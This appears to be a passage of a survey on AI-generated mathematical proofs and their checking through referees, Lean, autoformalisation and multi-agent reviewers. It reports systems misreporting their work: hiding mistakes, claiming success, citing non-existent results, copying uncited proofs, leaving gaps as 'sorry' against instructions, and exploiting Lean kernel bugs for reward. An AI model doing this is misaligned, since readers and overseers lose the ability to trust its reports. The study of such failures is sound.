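A correct proof can still fail to credit its sources. Problem 2 of the second batch adapts a theorem that Richard Schwartz published in 2025 about how short a strip of paper can be and still close up into a Möbius band. Schwartz changed the setting so that nobody could simply quote his theorem, and three systems solved the new problem by translating his proof. ProofCouncil followed parts of his paper line by line, including the term "T-patterns" and the labels B, T, D and H, without citing it. The UCLA harness cited two much older papers on the subject but not his. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited his paper, but not for the half of the proof that depends on it.

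The editors thought that a journal would probably have rejected ProofCouncil's solution immediately if a person had submitted it. It passed with minor revisions because the rules did not allow a correct proof to fail for poor citations. The referees flagged missing or wrong references in at least 11 of the 17 passing solutions, so the headline result of seven problems out of ten measures little besides correctness.

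It is harder to tell whether a missing reference means copying. Two solutions to Problem 1 used a technique that Dan Turetsky had published, without mentioning him. The referees called this a serious oversight if the system knew his work, which they thought it probably did because the title of his paper shares keywords with the problem. They could have asked a human author whether they knew the paper.

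Citation has improved since June. The October referees scored attribution separately and found adequate references in 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 solutions. They found them in 7 of the solutions from ProofCouncil, which uses the same model, so extra checking solves part of the problem.

### Why a wrong proof is expensive

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced its second-batch solutions for about $12 each, and two or three specialists then had to read every one. The cost of generating a solution has since fallen to under $4, but specialists still read them no faster. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto told Howlett that the models had solved perhaps eight problems in the first batch but also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage".

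The usual signs of quality don't help much in judging AI proofs. Referees for the second batch repeatedly noticed that AI solutions worked out routine parts in meticulous detail and hurried over the hardest steps. One correct solution even justified the identity $(d-1)-b=d-b-1$. When a person writes that carefully about small things, a reader can reasonably guess that they took at least as much care with the big ones. In an AI proof, a long, tidy argument is weak evidence that the crucial step holds. Litt says that models also overstate results from the literature or hide a mistake deep in a tedious calculation. Hairer told the Washington Post's Johnson (2026), in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, that it takes a lot of effort to convince oneself that an AI proof is right, and that the model "doesn't write in an honest way".

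Experts can sometimes reject a proof without finding the faulty line. Momus's solution to Problem 4 included two inequalities about boxes in four dimensions. Enlarging all the boxes by a factor $c$ multiplies the left side of each by $c^4$ and the right side by $c^5$, so neither inequality can hold at every scale. Question 4 of the first batch asked about polynomials whose roots are all real. Nikhil Srivastava, who posed it, saw that the model's strategy never used that condition. The statement is false without it, so the strategy could not have worked.

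Other errors take much longer to pin down. On Problem 8, ProofCouncil presented a crucial claim as a fact from the literature. The referees found that it wasn't in the literature, but suspected it was true and spent a lot of time working out how someone might prove it. Referees also disagree with each other. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) built a test for automatic proof checkers from the second batch, leaving out the weakest system. It kept only the solutions the referees agreed on, which left 16 of 29.

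A failed proof can also look nearly finished. On Question 2 of the first batch, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro made the same reduction as the human proof and then only had to show that a certain integral is not zero. That was the key point of the problem, and the method it tried next can't work. ProofCouncil reduced Problem 4 to a complicated inequality and gave no reason to think it was true or any easier to prove. These reductions, like those GPT-5.6 Pro offered Gowers, give a reader little idea of how much work is left.

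A system can also get stuck revising its own drafts. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that, on open problems from mathematicians at ETH Zurich, its system often kept patching one gap without getting closer to a complete proof. Trying several approaches in parallel might help, but it would cost much more.

A proof with an error can still be useful. An expert thought that ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 10 had the right approach and that a specialist could repair it in two days to a week. Within days of OpenAI's much larger October release, Leech and colleagues counted 3 withdrawn proofs and 14 repaired ones. They point out that repairs are normal in frontier mathematics.

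### Whether newer models admit failure

A system that reports having no proof saves readers most of the work of checking. Models tested on the 2025 USA olympiad almost always claimed success. In the first batch, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro reported that it could not answer Question 6, which asks whether a certain constant exists, but it correctly proved that the constant can't exceed 1/2. Gemini 3.0 Deep Think claimed a full proof of the same question, but its argument became vague toward the end. On Question 2, some runs noted that they had solved only a weaker problem, and others did not.

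In the second batch, 22 solutions failed. According to the editors' summaries, four of them contained a plain statement that they were incomplete. A fifth opened with such a statement but then mostly read like a finished proof. None of the five came from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, whose prompt told it not to return "until a complete proof is achieved", which left little room to report an incomplete one. Three of the five came from Momus, whose software inserted disclaimers into some outputs after technical faults, so these three statements may not reflect the model's own judgement.

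First Proof's third batch penalized wrong proofs, which the June rules had not done. Correctness scores ran from $-1$ to 1, and an unanswered problem scored 0. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one $-1$, a system that succeeds with probability $p$ expects $p-(1-p)=2p-1$, so answering raises its expected score only when $p$ is above one half. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Siege, Anthropic's harness, declined five of the ten problems. The results chart in First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) shows no unanswered problems for any other system. Humanize's overall score was negative.

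These cases suggest that AI systems have become somewhat more candid since 2025, but they don't show that newer models are more candid by themselves. The prompts, harnesses and scoring changed along with the models, and nobody ran the same model with and without the penalty. Declining to answer some problems didn't make Siege especially reliable. It answered five and got three right, while GPT-6 Astra answered all ten and got seven right.

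## Checking the reasoning with deduction engines, proof assistants and reviewers

Specialists can't read AI proofs as fast as models write them, so it makes sense for programs to do as much of the checking as possible. The safest arrangement is the one FunSearch uses for cap sets, where a model only makes suggestions and a separate program decides which to accept. This arrangement had its first striking success with proofs in olympiad geometry.

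### AlphaGeometry

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, pairs a language model with a deduction engine. The engine has a fixed list of geometric rules, such as "triangles with three pairs of equal sides have equal angles", and a component that does algebra with angles, ratios and lengths. It applies both to the premises until it can deduce nothing new. Its steps are all valid, but it can't add anything to the diagram. Many proofs need an extra point, and there are infinitely many possible points, so the language model chooses which to add.

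Their simplest example is a triangle $ABC$ with $AB=AC$, where the task is to show that the angles at $B$ and $C$ are equal:

1. The engine derives everything it can from $AB=AC$ and doesn't reach the conclusion.
2. The language model proposes a new point $D$, the midpoint of $BC$.
3. The engine now has $BD=DC$. The triangles $ABD$ and $ACD$ also share the side $AD$, and $AB=AC$, so all three sides match and the angle at $B$ equals the angle at $C$.
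4. Because $B$, $D$ and $C$ lie on one line, these are the angles of the original triangle.

If the model had proposed the midpoint of $AB$ instead, the engine would have derived some true but useless facts, and the model would have had to propose another point.

Trinh and colleagues trained the model without any human proofs. They generated nearly a billion random sets of premises, ran the engine on them, and traced each conclusion back to the premises it needed. Sometimes the proof used a point that the theorem didn't mention. For instance, if a random diagram contained an isosceles triangle and the midpoint of its base, the proof that the base angles are equal would use the midpoint. About 9% of the resulting 100 million proofs had such a point, and the model learned from these which points to add.

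They tested the system on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, writing whole proofs | 0 |
| Best earlier program, which used algebra | 10 |
| The deduction engine alone | 14 |
| The engine with points suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| The engine with hand-written rules for adding points | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

Most of the solved problems needed only the deduction engine, and a general-purpose model's suggestions added only one more. The language model looks even less essential in light of HAGeo, a later system described in the 2026 survey *AI for Mathematics*. HAGeo reached gold-medal level using fixed rules for adding midpoints, reflections and intersections, with no neural network. DeepMind's successor system, AlphaGeometry2, still uses a language model. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with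 AlphaGeometry2* (2025) describes its richer geometry language and the use of Gemini to translate problems into that language.

The engine works only on problems that can be translated into its language. The first version could express 75% of the IMO's geometry problems, but not geometric inequalities or combinatorial geometry problems. Most of mathematics has no engine that can list every consequence of a given set of premises, so checking proofs in general needs a different kind of program.

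### How Lean checks a proof

Lean lets people define almost any mathematical object and state theorems about it, but somebody has to supply the proof. Here is a complete theorem with its proof, similar to an example in the official textbook of Lean:

```
theorem flip_and (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P := by
  intro h
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The first line is the statement that for any two propositions $P$ and $Q$, if "P and Q" holds then "Q and P" holds. The lines below it are tactics, small programs that change what remains to be proved.

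| Tactic | What it does | Left to prove |
|---|---|---|
| `intro h` | Assumes "P and Q" and names this assumption `h` | Q and P |
| `constructor` | Splits the goal into two | Q; P |
| `exact h.right` | Proves Q with the second half of `h` | P |
| `exact h.left` | Proves P with the first half of `h` | nothing |

The tactics together build a proof term, which records the whole argument in Lean's basic language. Here the term amounts to `fun h => ⟨h.right, h.left⟩`, a function that takes a proof of "P and Q" and returns its two halves in the opposite order. Lean's kernel, a small program that only checks such terms, then confirms that the function proves the statement. The kernel rejects any term that doesn't prove the theorem, so a tactic that is badly written or chosen at random by a language model can't make Lean accept a wrong proof.

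Longer proofs use definitions and theorems from the Mathlib library. For example, a proof that $n^2+n+41$ is always odd can use Mathlib's definition of "odd" and its theorem that $n(n+1)$ is always even. Without the library, every proof would have to start from the definition of a whole number.

Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, which closes any goal without proving it, so people can outline a proof first and fill in the gaps later. A command lists the axioms a theorem depends on, including any that somebody has added, and shows whether a `sorry` remains.

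### When the checker itself has a fault

The kernel is a program and can have bugs. These are unlikely to affect ordinary users, but a system trained with a reward for each proof Lean accepts may stumble on a bug and learn to use it. For example, *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes how a search tactic in older versions of Lean could report success although the theorem had never passed the kernel, and how at least three proofs credited to DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this.

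Lean's developers advise users to treat unreviewed AI proofs as possibly malicious and recommend checking them with a tool called comparator. The user writes a trusted file containing only the statement, and comparator checks that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement, with the same underlying definitions and no extra axioms. It can run the proof through several independently written kernels, so a bug could let an invalid proof through only if it affected all of them.

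In July 2026 people found two kernel bugs within a week. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and according to Lean's release notes, comparator was immune to it. The other, described in Lean's notes of 28 July, let a malicious program obtain a proof of "False", from which every statement follows, and comparator did not stop it. The second kernel, nanoda, didn't have this bug but had an unrelated one, and a single proof could exploit both. *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* discusses a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous question about whole numbers, that passed both kernels this way. The developers fixed the Lean bug. It could be triggered only by programming Lean in an unusual way, never by an ordinary proof, so it gives little reason to doubt existing theorems. But independent kernels protect much better against accidental errors than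 against a person or training process that searches for exploits. Lean now ships with five kernels, two of which have themselves been formally verified, and the public Lean Kernel Arena tests kernels on valid and invalid proofs.

### Searching for proofs with Lean's feedback

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) presents AlphaProof, a system that treats a Lean proof as a one-player game. The position is the list of assumptions and remaining goals, and a move is a tactic. Each move loses a point, so shorter proofs score higher. A neural network takes the position as input, proposes several tactics and estimates how many moves are left. A search program tries the tactics in Lean, drops those that fail, and spends most of its time on the positions that look promising.

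The estimate gives partial credit for an unfinished proof, which FunSearch's designers lacked in 2023. When a tactic splits a goal, every part needs a proof, but AlphaProof counts only the longest branch, so the four-tactic proof of `flip_and` counts as three. The search works first on the part that looks hardest, which makes sense because proving the easy parts is useless if the hard one fails.

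AlphaProof needed far more training problems than people had ever written in Lean, so a version of Gemini translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements, many of them alternative translations of the same problem. On 50 typical IMO problems, Gemini's first translation was correct only 60% of the time, and 33% of the time in combinatorics. These errors did little harm in training, because a wrong translation is still a true or false statement, and AlphaProof could practise by trying to prove or disprove it.

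At the 2024 IMO, people translated the five non-geometry problems into formal language by hand. Four of them required finding an answer before proving it, so Gemini guessed hundreds of candidates and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of them. AlphaProof then solved three of the five problems, after two to three days of extra training on variants of each one. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

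Newer systems have gone well past this. On the 2025 Putnam competition for US and Canadian undergraduates, Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems in Lean, and AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026). Many current systems also work more simply. In AlphaProof Nexus, which Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) describe in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, a general language model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) edits the Lean file directly:

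1. A person supplies the statement, with `sorry` in place of the proof.
2. The model writes part of a proof, often with new lemmas that it leaves as `sorry` for the time being.
3. Lean compiles the file, and the model uses any error messages to revise it.
4. If gaps remain when a session ends, the model adds notes on what it learned, and the next session starts from there.

Their work on Erdős problem 125 is an example of this loop. Take the whole numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and those whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question is whether the sums of one number from each set make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to any limit. The model concluded that they do not and wrote four main lemmas. AlphaProof, which the model could call, proved three. The model judged the fourth too big a step and split it into smaller lemmas. One was that some powers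 of 3 are almost equal to powers of 4, and another used these near-equalities to find large gaps among the sums. AlphaProof then proved all the remaining lemmas.

This version of the system, which also kept a ranked store of partial proofs, produced DeepMind's nine solutions to Erdős problems in May. Tsoukalas and colleagues then gave those nine problems to a basic version with only the language model and Lean, which also solved them all. The full system was two to five times cheaper on two of the hard problems and about twice as expensive on most of the others. Because they ran the basic version only on problems the full system had solved, we can't tell whether it would have solved any that the full system missed. Neither AlphaProof's own search without the language model nor the basic version with smaller models solved any of the nine.

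In AlphaGeometry, the symbolic engine found the deductions and the language model only suggested points to add to the diagram. In AlphaProof Nexus, a language model plans the proof and writes most of its steps, and Lean identifies the steps that fail. Lean still guarantees the logic, but the model supplies most of it, so these results count as evidence that language models can deduce.

Lean also exposes the habits that make AI proofs in ordinary language so time-consuming to read. In failed attempts, the model often moved the whole difficulty into a single lemma that restated the problem, then left that lemma as `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, even when told not to. In other cases it labeled a lemma an established result when no such result existed. A reader might have missed these gaps in an ordinary proof, but in Lean the lemma stays marked as unproved until someone proves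 it.

### Translating mathematics into Lean

Translation into Lean, or autoformalisation, covers both a theorem's statement and its proof, but Lean reliably checks only the proof. It rejects a badly translated proof, whereas a badly translated statement can still compile and may be easier to prove than an accurate one.

*Paper2Lean* (2026) gives one of the better measurements of how often translation into Lean preserves meaning. The system translated 20 research papers in full, and four experts compared its statements with the originals. Of 494 statements, 473 (95.7%) kept their meaning. The other 21, spread over seven papers, all had complete proofs that Lean accepted. The system could revise a statement while working on its proof, so some of the changes in meaning may have come from statements that were hard to prove.

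Some bad translations into Lean can be caught automatically. Hubert and colleagues had trusted translations of some problems, and had AlphaProof try to prove that a new translation was equivalent to the trusted one. This check is rigorous, but it only works when a correct translation already exists. Tsoukalas and colleagues used an easier test on conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. Before attempting a conjecture, their agent had to prove that the Lean definition gave the right first few terms of the sequence. The agent then proved 44 of 492 conjectures whose statements also passed a manual review.

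### Proving the wrong statement

The twin prime conjecture says that for every number $N$ there is a larger prime $p$ such that $p+2$ is also prime. Here is a version that Lean accepts, with a one-line proof:

```
theorem twin_primes :
    ∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > N → (p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime) :=
  fun N => ⟨0, fun h => absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero N)⟩
```

The statement should be "$p>N$ **and** both $p$ and $p+2$ are prime", but the arrow makes it "**if** $p>N$, then both are prime". The proof chooses $p=0$. Since zero is never greater than $N$, the "if" condition is false and the implication holds automatically. The proof is valid, but it doesn't show that there are infinitely many twin primes.

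Lean's conventions create less obvious traps. In the natural numbers, which start at 0 in Lean, $2-3$ is defined as 0 because the result must also be a natural number. Lean also defines $2/0$ and the real square root of $-1$ as 0. These conventions are harmless to someone who knows them, but they can make a sensible formula mean something else. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran programs that look for such traps on 13 versions of five popular sets of Lean problems, about 10,000 statements in total. They got 4,833 warnings, many of them repeats because several of the sets are copies of one another. In 398 cases the programs proved that there was an error, such as a false theorem or contradictory assumptions.

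One such contradiction came from a problem about the shortest period of a sequence. The Lean version assumed that no number smaller than $N$ is a period. But 0 is smaller than $N$, and it counts as a period because every sequence repeats itself after zero steps. No sequence satisfies the assumption, so any statement can be proved from it.

Another problem is to find the integer solutions of $x^2+y^2-1=4xy$. Setting $u=y-2x$ turns the equation into $u^2-3x^2=1$, and the solutions come from $u+x\sqrt3=(2+\sqrt3)^n$. The source had swapped $u$ and $x$ in the last formula, so the problem was already wrong before it was translated. The Lean version also left out the definition of $u$, so the swapped formula had to hold for every $u$ and every $n$. Taking $x=1$, $y=0$, $u=0$ and $n=1$ gives $1=2+\sqrt3$, which is false.

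The auditors can be wrong too. Their main example of a missing condition is a linear algebra exercise about a linear map $T$ on a space $V$, which asks for a subspace that meets the kernel of $T$ only in 0 and has the same image under $T$ as $V$. The Lean version doesn't say that $V$ is finite-dimensional, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues say the theorem needs this. The theorem is true without it, because every subspace of a vector space has a complement, even in infinite dimensions, and a complement of the kernel has both properties. The Lean statement is therefore more general than the exercise.

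The right statement of an open problem can be unclear. Erdős problem 125 and part of problem 741 ask about the "density" of a set, and the Lean versions used natural density, the limit of the set's share of the numbers up to $N$. That limit doesn't always exist. Tsoukalas and colleagues' agent found proofs for this reading, after which the question changed to lower density for one problem and upper density for the other. The agent solved those versions as well. On a problem from Ben Green's list of open questions, the agent proved a version about real-valued functions. Green then explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. The team found a likely counterexample to that version numerically, and the agent proved that it works.

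The Lean version of a research result can also differ from the original. Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *LeanReviewBench* that one of OpenAI's manuscripts concerns two-dimensional complexes, which are shapes built from triangles, while its Lean version omits the condition on dimension. OpenAI's documentation says so, but a reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof wouldn't know about the omission.

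Checking a statement takes much less reading than checking a proof. OpenAI's August release of ten results was 249 pages long, and noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) notes that someone who trusts Lean has only twelve statements to read. But those statements depend on definitions, which depend on other definitions. Qiu and colleagues cite a formal project on Brownian motion in which the main theorem depends on 227 connected items. A tool that ignores everything used only in proofs reduced these to 14 items that a person should read.

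Models can help experts check whether Lean statements match the intended mathematics, but can't yet replace them. Qiu and colleagues collected 197 cases from real Lean projects, 110 of which had a mismatch. The best of six models, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged 82.7% correctly. The two scores they report imply that it missed 18 of the 110 mismatches and wrongly flagged 16 of the 87 good translations. If it did equally well on the 494 statements of *Paper2Lean*, it would flag about 105, of which 18 would be real mismatches, and miss three. An expert could then read 105 statements instead of 494, but the unflagged statements could still contain mismatches. The scores may also be somewhat too high, because another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, supplied most of the reference answers and people settled only the cases where it was unsure.

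### Proofs that explain nothing

Lean can confirm by direct calculation that $n^2+n+41$ is prime for every $n$ from 0 to 39. This proof is complete, but it doesn't explain why the run is so long. The explanation is a special property of the number system built from $\sqrt{-163}$, which the forty calculations don't reveal. Lean's kernel treats a proof by calculation and a proof based on this property alike. De Toffoli and Duede make a version of this point, on a much larger scale, in their complaint about the Riemann proof.

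Mathematicians can learn from formal proofs, but someone has to read them and translate them back into ordinary language. Tsoukalas and colleagues' agent proved that a standard optimisation method converges faster than anyone had previously shown. They translated the proof and published it, and other researchers have since extended the result. Their collaborators also learned from failed attempts, because Lean had already checked everything except the marked gaps and they could concentrate on those. AlphaGeometry's proof of a 2004 olympiad problem never used one of the premises, so the theorem holds more generally than stated.

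### Models as referees

Most proofs by AI are in ordinary language, which a kernel cannot check, and the easiest check is to ask another model to look for mistakes. But the second model may make the same ones. Suppose each of two referees misses 20% of wrong proofs. If their mistakes are independent, only 4% of wrong proofs get past both, but if they miss the same proofs, 20% still do. Measured results have been mixed at best. Nearly two thirds of the Erdős answers that Aletheia's own checker passed were wrong. *M2F* (2026), a system that translates textbooks and papers into Lean, uses models to sort its statements but leaves the decision to a person because reviewing models can share errors.

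*QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system of the same name that tries to make language models more effective referees by dividing the work among several agents. In its mode for hard problems, one agent breaks the theorem into precise intermediate claims and a second writes the proof. A third compares the statement that was proved with the original, word by word, looks up each citation, and checks that the intermediate claims add up to the theorem. A fourth agent checks the steps of the proof only if it passes all these tests. The checking agents see the finished proof but not the reasoning that led to it. If the proof fails, another agent decides whether to repair it, change the plan or start again, because models left to themselves tend to drop a plan at the first difficulty.

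The proof-writing agent also has to mark the steps that are new and hard, and write those out in full detail. This rule is meant to stop it from elaborating on routine steps while rushing through the hard ones. When An and colleagues removed the rule on a problem that needed an upper and a lower bound, the agent worked out the easier lower bound and only sketched the upper one. QED solved this problem and a similar one, while GPT-5.5 Pro, given a single prompt, failed on both in all ten attempts.

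Experts contributed 18 research projects with no known solution, and QED solved five, at about $50 to $1,000 each. In the runs where GPT-5.5 did the checking, QED accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and the experts agreed with all 17. That is much better than Aletheia's record, but 17 is a small sample. A checker that was wrong about 16% of the proofs it accepted would still accept 17 correct proofs in a row about one time in twenty. The 17 proofs also aren't independent tests, because several must have come from the same project. Nobody reports how many of the 197 rejected proofs were correct, so the checkers may simply have been very strict.

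An and colleagues say that in early versions, where one model wrote and checked proofs in separate sessions, the checker too often missed the kinds of mistakes the model itself made. Yet the 17 good verdicts came from a setup in which GPT-5.5 did both jobs. Shared blind spots evidently matter less when the checks are narrow and specific, or when the model is better, but the experiment can't separate these two effects.

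### The experts' time

An and colleagues had to design their study around how much their experts could read. They didn't test QED with each part removed on all 18 projects, because that would have multiplied the number of proofs to review. Outside probability theory, they asked the expert on each problem to judge at most one proof, and didn't send a corrected one if it was wrong. Checkers that cut 214 candidates to 17 make such a study possible, but testing whether the checkers are reliable also takes experts' time.

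Formal proof changes experts' work more than it reduces it. For the nine Erdős problems, Lean verified every step, but the DeepMind team still had experts confirm that each Lean statement matched the question Erdős had asked. *From Solvers to Research* lists the questions that remain: whether the result is new, who deserves credit, and whether it matters. A specialist can often judge a statement in minutes, whereas checking a proof can take weeks, but settling novelty and credit still requires searching the literature.

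## The long proofs of 2026 and what they show about deduction

Checking that a proof is correct doesn't show how a system found it. A system might produce a long, correct proof because it deduces reliably, or because it makes an enormous number of guesses and something discards the bad ones. The proofs that OpenAI and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge published between August and December 2026 bear on this question, partly because the computing and human help behind them varied so much.

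### Ten results in August

On 1 August OpenAI published results on ten problems whose main questions had seen no progress for at least a decade. One is Ehrhart's volume conjecture, about convex shapes whose centre of mass is the only grid point inside them. In the plane, the triangle with corners $(-1,-1)$, $(2,-1)$ and $(-1,2)$ has area 4.5, the largest possible for such a shape. The conjecture gives the maximum volume in every dimension.

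An internal version of OpenAI's Astra model found the arguments, and people then prepared the manuscripts with it. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the model translated each argument into Lean only afterwards. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that the Lean files contain no `sorry`. OpenAI put the token cost of all ten solutions at roughly $2,000, but that figure excludes failed attempts. OpenAI called the ten "a selection", and its researcher Noam Brown wrote that the team had tried other major problems without success, though without spending much on each.

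Brown's remark appears in a post by the blogger thezvi, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, which also describes the closest thing to a replication. Alpöge gave the same ten problems to Claude Fable with a generic prompt and no internet access, and left it to work alone. It solved five within 24 hours. Its argument on the Ehrhart conjecture was almost exactly the same as Astra's. It is therefore unlikely that those five results came from a lucky run by one model. But Alpöge already knew that an AI could solve each problem, which nobody knows about an ordinary open problem.

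In 2016, the computer scientist Henry Yuen proved a weaker form of one of the ten results. About a month before the announcement, he tried GPT-5.5 on the full version, and it made little progress. He writes that Astra's proof starts where his paper stopped and gets past its limits with techniques that specialists in neighbouring fields probably know. He couldn't tell from OpenAI's account of the model's thinking why anyone would have tried that approach.

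### Navier–Stokes in September

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Millennium Prize problem on these equations is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time, despite viscosity, which tends to smooth out the motion. One version of the problem lets an outside force act on the fluid. Mathematicians had sometimes used forces that weren't smooth to make fluids behave oddly, but according to Quanta Magazine, the prize problem requires a smooth one.

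OpenAI's system found a flow that starts at rest and breaks down. A vortex spirals inward and stretches into a long, thin shape, spinning faster as it shrinks, while its total energy stays finite. The acceleration, pressure and viscosity terms in the equations all become huge, and the proof has to show that they cancel, leaving only a smooth force.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the work went:

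1. On 1 September, after hearing a rumour that two Millennium problems had fallen, staff set groups of AI agents to work on all the open ones and on some easier related questions.
2. Some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others tried to prove that they can break down.
3. Nearly 100 agents working for about 50 hours settled an easier question, about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity.
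4. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution.
5. They also used OpenAI's coding tool to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others.
6. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to put it into Lean and check it.

The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes and 300 billion on all the problems together. The software developer Simon Willison calculates that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, so the Navier–Stokes share would cost about $6.5 million. People wrote none of the mathematics, but they decided where the agents should look, and they knew from the rumour that an answer might be within reach.

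The rumour turned out to concern unpublished work by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had solved the version of the Euler problem that includes an outside force. OpenAI acknowledges that they solved it first and denies having seen their work. It says anonymised data from their use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it can't rule this out. According to Axios, in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the dispute raises the question of whether researchers can safely use the labs' tools on unpublished discoveries. In November Alpöge and Buckmaster proved that a flow can break down with no outside force, a stronger result than OpenAI's.

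### The October release and its denominators

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 papers in 372 groups. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Leech and colleagues took the other shares from OpenAI's repository.

| | Share of the 372 | Approximate number | Share of the 4,000 attempted |
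|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution, according to OpenAI | 63% | 234 | 6% |
| Special case only | 27% | 100 | 2.5% |
| Complete proof in Lean | 42% | 156 | 4% |

The model fully solved about one problem in seventeen. Leech and colleagues compare its overall rate of 9% with 45% for an earlier OpenAI announcement. The drop could simply reflect a longer and harder list of problems.

Of the 372, three were withdrawn and fourteen repaired in the first four days, or just under 5%. That is a minimum, because few people had read any of them by then. The mathematician Henry Wilton, who cares about more than a dozen of the problems, expected it to take months to go through those proofs and found that the write-ups varied wildly in quality. His comments are in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026).

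Some of the proofs also depend on others. The proof that no algorithm can decide whether an equation has a solution in fractions takes 62 pages and uses two other new results from the same release. If each of the three proofs had a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the full argument would have about an 86% chance of being right as written.

### What the zeta theorem excludes

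The strongest result in the release concerns the Riemann zeta function. It starts as a sum over all whole numbers, and Euler noticed that the sum equals a product over the primes:

$$\zeta(s)=1+\frac1{2^s}+\frac1{3^s}+\cdots=\frac1{1-2^{-s}}\cdot\frac1{1-3^{-s}}\cdot\frac1{1-5^{-s}}\cdots$$

The zeta function's sum over whole numbers and product over primes agree because every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way. *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026) illustrates this with interactive pictures. The two formulas work only when the real part of $s$ is above 1, but the function extends to other complex numbers. The zeros that matter for primes have real parts between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis says that these real parts are all 1/2.

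OpenAI's theorem excludes zeros with real part above 7/8. Because the zeros in the strip are symmetric about its middle line, none lie below 1/8 either, so a quarter of the strip has no zeros. *A conditional bound Λ≤0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) states that the theorem also covers every Dirichlet $L$-function (a relative of zeta that tracks primes by their remainders) and a family of similar functions over a larger number system.

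The number of primes up to $x$ is close to $\mathrm{Li}(x)$, which is easy to compute. *Consequences of progress toward the Riemann Hypothesis* (Cook, 2026) compares the bounds on the error in this approximation. The last column sets the unknown constant factor to 1.

| No zeros with real part above | Bound on the error, up to a constant factor | At $x=10^{80}$ |
|---|---|---|
| No fixed boundary (before October) | $x/e^{cL^{0.6}/(\log L)^{0.2}}$, where $L=\log x$ | depends on $c$ |
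| 7/8 | $x^{7/8}\log x$ | $2\times10^{72}$ |
| 1/2 | $x^{1/2}\log x$ | $2\times10^{42}$ |

There are about $5\times10^{77}$ primes up to $10^{80}$, so an error of $2\times10^{72}$ is about four parts in a million. The old bound, divided by $x$, shrinks more slowly than any fixed negative power of $x$.

### How a bounded sum rules out zeros

The overall strategy of such a proof fits in four steps:

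1. Turn Euler's product upside down. This gives $1/\zeta(s)=(1-2^{-s})(1-3^{-s})(1-5^{-s})\cdots$, and multiplying out the brackets gives a sum of terms $\mu(n)/n^s$. Here $\mu(n)$ is 1 if $n$ is a product of an even number of different primes, $-1$ if the number is odd, and 0 if a prime repeats. For example, $\mu(6)=1$, $\mu(30)=-1$ and $\mu(4)=0$.
2. Wherever $\zeta$ is zero, $1/\zeta$ is infinite. To exclude zeros from a region, it is enough to show that $1/\zeta$ stays finite there.
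3. Let $M(x)$ be the sum of $\mu(n)$ over all $n$ up to $x$. When the real part of $s$ is above 1,
$$\frac1{\zeta(s)}=s\int_1^\infty\frac{M(x)}{x^{s+1}}\,dx.$$
4. Suppose that $M(x)$ never exceeds $Cx^\theta$ in size, for some constants $C$ and $\theta$. If $s$ has real part $\sigma>\theta$, the integral is at most $C/(\sigma-\theta)$. The formula therefore extends to all such $s$, $1/\zeta$ is finite there, and $\zeta$ has no zeros to the right of $\theta$.

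Each $\mu(n)$ is at most 1 in size, so $M(x)$ is at most $x$ in size. This is the case $\theta=1$, which rules out no new zeros of the zeta function. Any smaller exponent, even 0.999, would rule out zeros in a strip of fixed width, but nobody had been able to prove such a bound.

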